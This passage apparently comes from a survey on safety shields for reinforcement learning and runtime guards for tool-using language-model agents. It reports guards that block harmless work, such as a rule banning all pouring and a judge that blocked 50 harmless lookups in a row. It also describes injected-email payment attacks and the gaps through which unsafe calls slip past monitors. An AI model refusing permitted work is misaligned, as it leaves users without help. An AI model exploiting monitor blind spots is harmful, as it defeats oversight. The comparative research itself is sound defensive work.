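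| Option shield (POS) | One-step rules and a set of options | Until the option ends | None while the critic is still learning | Pretraining, or violations while learning | One critic evaluation per option | Can end an option in an unrecoverable state |
| SPICE | Learned, roughly linear near the current state | Five steps in tests | Minimum probability of safety, if a safe sequence always exists | An initial round without a shield | A small optimisation problem | Misses later dangers |
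| AMBS | Learned world model | 15 steps, plus a critic's estimate | Statistical, if the model is accurate enough | Violations while the model learns | 512 imagined futures | Model errors accumulate |
| MPS | Exact simulator, backup policy and resting states | Unlimited | Worst case, if the simulator is exact | Designing the backup policy | One simulated path | Can get stuck in front of obstacles |
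| Predictive safety filter | Model with bounded error; terminal set with a known controller | Unlimited | Chosen probability, if the error is small enough | Finding the terminal set and safety margins | An optimisation over the whole plan | May find no plan in time |
| DMPS | Same as MPS, plus a reward function | Unlimited for safety; five steps for reward in tests | Same as MPS | Same as MPS | Same as MPS, plus 0.4 s when the shield intervenes | Planning is too slow for many robots |

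Symbolic and planning-based methods can both cover an unlimited horizon. The main difference is that a game-based shield does its computation before it is used, while MPS does it at every step.

Doing the safety analysis at run time avoids analysing states the agent never visits, but it makes the time per decision important. Banerjee and colleagues found that the amount of search their planner needed to reach the end of its horizon grew roughly exponentially as the horizon lengthened from two steps to nine. A game-based shield has the opposite problem. For example, Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of every action in every state before training starts.

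Some methods reduce the modelling effort instead. Heck and colleagues describe shields that build an approximate safety model while the agent trains, by inferring a finite-state machine from observed behaviour. They note that such models could support a provable guarantee if their accuracy is guaranteed.

Other methods combine the two approaches. A planner can use a symbolic shield to remove unsafe branches from its search tree, so it considers only allowed actions. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a learned model ranks the possible actions, and a separate shield for each type of robot checks them. The paper evaluates the model and shields together, because a good ranking is of little use if the shield rejects the highest-ranked actions.

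### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of REVEL and a planner would give both the same model, specification and computing budget.

Both methods could use REVEL's worst-case model. The planner would calculate every state the agent might reach at each step, rather than a single path, and accept a plan only if all of those states are safe and the ones at the final step lie in a known safe region. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar check. This check would allow a test on REVEL's noisy roads. Testing on the rotating gates would first require building a worst-case model for them, and the hours spent on that should count as part of the result.

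Both methods should be given the same specification, with the same unsafe states to avoid for the same length of time. A guarantee that covers only 200 steps allows a car to end the episode at full speed just short of a wall. MPS would require the car to be able to stop, which reduces reward but protects the car after the episode ends.

Banerjee and colleagues do not compare DMPS's training time with REVEL's, but published figures allow a rough estimate. REVEL spent 5,315 seconds on shield updates for the mountain car. At 0.4 seconds per planned step, DMPS could plan about 13,300 steps in that time. Training lasts 200,000 steps, so DMPS would spend longer on planning than REVEL spent on shield updates if it intervened on more than 7% of steps. On the two-dimensional road, the threshold is 49%. Which method takes less time therefore depends on how often the learning agent proposes unsafe actions.

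The learning algorithm, the rewards and any penalty for rejected actions should also be the same. One experiment could then use a single invariant and change only what replaces a rejected action: the verified controller's action, a random safe action or a planned one. This would show how much planning adds to performance once safety is assured. Jin and colleagues did something similar on small grids when they compared stopping with planning.

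A second experiment could keep the replacement action fixed and vary the safety check. In a small environment, researchers can compute every recoverable state, so they could count how many safe actions REVEL's invariant and the MPS simulation each reject.

Either experiment would need more than five runs per method. On the one-dimensional road, DMPS earned 13 points more than REVEL, but REVEL's standard deviation was 16. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 15 runs.

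## The same choice in language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as functions that read an inbox, book a flight or run code. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and writes the next call. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each call is an action, and a guard that can block a call is a shield.

A sequence of tool calls can do harm even if each call looks ordinary. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compare two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a supplier the user has paid before in one run, and to an account that appears only in the text of an email in the other. Because both runs use the same type of call, a rule about transfers in general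 would allow both or block both. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, warns similarly about private data that ends up in a public message.

For the car approaching a wall, speed and distance were enough to judge an action. A tool call doesn't include the source of its contents, so a guard has to check the agent's earlier steps as well as predict what the call will do.

### Trigger, condition, response

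*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money. The condition might be that the recipient is not a family member. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, take a preset action or make the model reconsider.

In a simulated home, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the risky instructions in some categories. With 12 handwritten rules, it carried out none, but it also completed fewer safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). One rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that must stay dry, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. Handwritten rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios tested.

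The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a code-writing agent tried to run. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, although human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Each check took a few milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model o1 write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. In the home, they caught 71% of the unsafe cases. (The paper also reports that they stopped 95.6% of the risky cases, which does not fit a recall of 71%.) One generated rule banned pouring altogether, so the agent could not water a plant.

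Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProbGuard* that such rules act only when a violation is imminent. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it starts boiling water and then goes to fetch a package, the rule does not stop it at the door, because no violation is imminent yet. A designer could forbid leaving the kitchen with the stove on, but that would also rule out harmless short trips.

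### Rules from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automatically turns companies' existing written policies into rules. A language model extracts rules from the documents and translates them into temporal logic. It then makes vague rules more precise, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the type of action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the rules for that type and uses search and checking tools to find out which of their conditions hold.

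Each rule has a learned weight. The guard gives acting and not acting a probability proportional to e^*w*, where *w* is the total weight of the rules each option satisfies. It allows the action only if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε,

where the user sets ε. Suppose the only relevant rule has a weight of 2 and the action would break it. Acting then gets a probability of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 and not acting gets 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so the guard blocks the action if ε is 0. These numbers measure how well an action fits the rules. Unlike the probabilities in a probabilistic logic shield, they do not estimate the chance of an accident.

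Chen and colleagues tested the guard on recorded runs from six web environments. It classified 90.4% of runs correctly under one type of attack and 91.7% under another, with false alarms in 4.8% of safe runs on average. It also identified 90.1% of the broken rules. Checking a run took more than 30 seconds and about ten queries to GPT-4o.

The guard was less effective when it advised an agent during its tasks. On average, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64%, so more than a third still broke a rule.

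### Using the history

Rules can also refer to earlier calls. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, including one that requires approval before a payment, and applied them to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70% of the runs in which an attack had succeeded, but also 29% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment, whether or not a user would have approved it.

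A more specific rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data, so it works only if that data is trustworthy. The rule reduced false alarms in the banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. The sample had only 25 harmless banking runs, but the rule also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700.

A rule about the past can give an early warning. In 52% of the successful attacks, one of the five general rules flagged a call before the final harmful one, typically one call earlier. In 18%, the first warning came at the harmful call, and in 30% there was no warning.

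### Predicting from past runs

*ProbGuard* describes a monitor that predicts violations instead. The monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
2. The system records past runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state in which it was in the kitchen with the stove off, or 17%. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain.
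3. From the chain, the system calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. This is 0 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

The chain describes what the agent usually does, not the safest thing it could do. A low probability may therefore mean that the agent tends to act unsafely in a state from which it could easily recover. In that case, warning the model may be enough.

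The table shows the results for a household agent using GPT-4o-mini. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
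| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed only one task in ten. Warning the model led to half as many unsafe runs as stopping it at a threshold of 0.3, and the agent completed about as many tasks.

The researchers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violations, and in three scenarios less than a second before. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to make a prediction, so the shortest warning was useless. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.7 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

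The researchers built each chain from only 30 runs. To be 95% confident that the predicted probability was within 0.1 of the true one, they would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen statements captured everything in the history that affects the future. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a similar chain with much less computation, and reports that the point of no return depends on the type of task.

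### Predicting with a language model

A guard can also use a language model to predict what a proposed call will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such prediction recognises long-term risks better than reacting to each call, but that it depends on the model's reasoning and the quality of the safety policy.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: no prediction, a prediction tool that the agent may consult, and a compulsory check that blocks calls when it predicts a violation. The table gives scores out of 100 for office-style digital tasks.

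| Model | Rule adherence: no prediction | Optional | Compulsory | Task completion: no prediction | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check improved adherence for all four models, while the optional tool reduced it for two of them. In simulated household tasks, however, the compulsory check raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one model, Gemini. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in the digital tasks and about three times as many in the household ones.

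Several models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next call. Their overall accuracy could still be high because most calls are harmless.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues ran each call in a separate copy of the environment and used the real outcome instead of a prediction. Qwen's adherence was 84.7, no better than with predictions. Agents still broke rules later in the task, as one would expect from a check that covers only one step.

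Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised adherence by 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that agents do not properly use predictions. But the guard kept its original verdicts in that test and could still block the same kinds of calls, so the result mainly shows that the explanations helped the agent complete tasks.

### Looking ahead in the rules

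*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that looks ahead through the rules rather than predicting the world. A language model translates a company manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns that logic into the same kind of game used by the shield for the hot-water tank. The shield blocks a call if it breaks a rule now or makes a later violation unavoidable.

For example, suppose a manual requires the agent to read a record and report on it, and forbids reading records once they are in the archive. Archiving the record before reading it breaks neither rule at that moment, but it makes the report impossible, so the shield would block the archiving.

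The shield also suggests a permitted call that makes progress, and it normally prevents the agent from finishing before it has completed every required step. Without such guidance, an agent can get stuck, much as model predictive shielding can leave a car stuck in front of an obstacle. In one flight-booking task, AgentSpec's rules blocked a forbidden business-class ticket in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any booking. In another task, DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

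Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. Across four sets of tasks, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by 14 to 27 percentage points, to between 40% and 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 3 to 14 points. The small open model Gemma 4 solved 16% of retail tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR.

The remaining failures may have several causes. Translating the manual requires a strong model, and nothing proves the translation correct. A second language model must interpret free-text results during the task. The shield looks ahead only when checking the choice of tools, and it checks a call's arguments, such as the ticket class, only for the current step.

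### Assumptions that fail here

Many of the earlier shields choose from a small set of actions, but a tool call can contain any text. A message of 100 letters and spaces has about 10¹⁴³ possible versions, so a shield cannot search them all even one step ahead. MENTOR handles structured arguments with a logic solver, but it cannot check what an agent writes to a person.

Model predictive shielding needs an exact simulator and a safe way to stop. No simulator can reliably predict how a customer will answer an email, and stopping an agent partway through a task can be unsafe, as when a household robot halts in the hallway and leaves the stove on. A guard also cannot take back a message that the agent has already sent. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a guard that checks the record before each new model step. The guard reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%, but it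 cannot undo a completed call. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, most systems detect or block unsafe behaviour, and repairing its effects remains the main challenge.

It is also harder to list every unsafe state for a language-model agent than for a driving task. In one collection of 483 attacks, 136 ended with a type of action, such as a calendar change, that none of Kekatos and colleagues' five rules covered. In another collection, the rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, because the harm was usually in the meaning of a text, such as dangerous advice.
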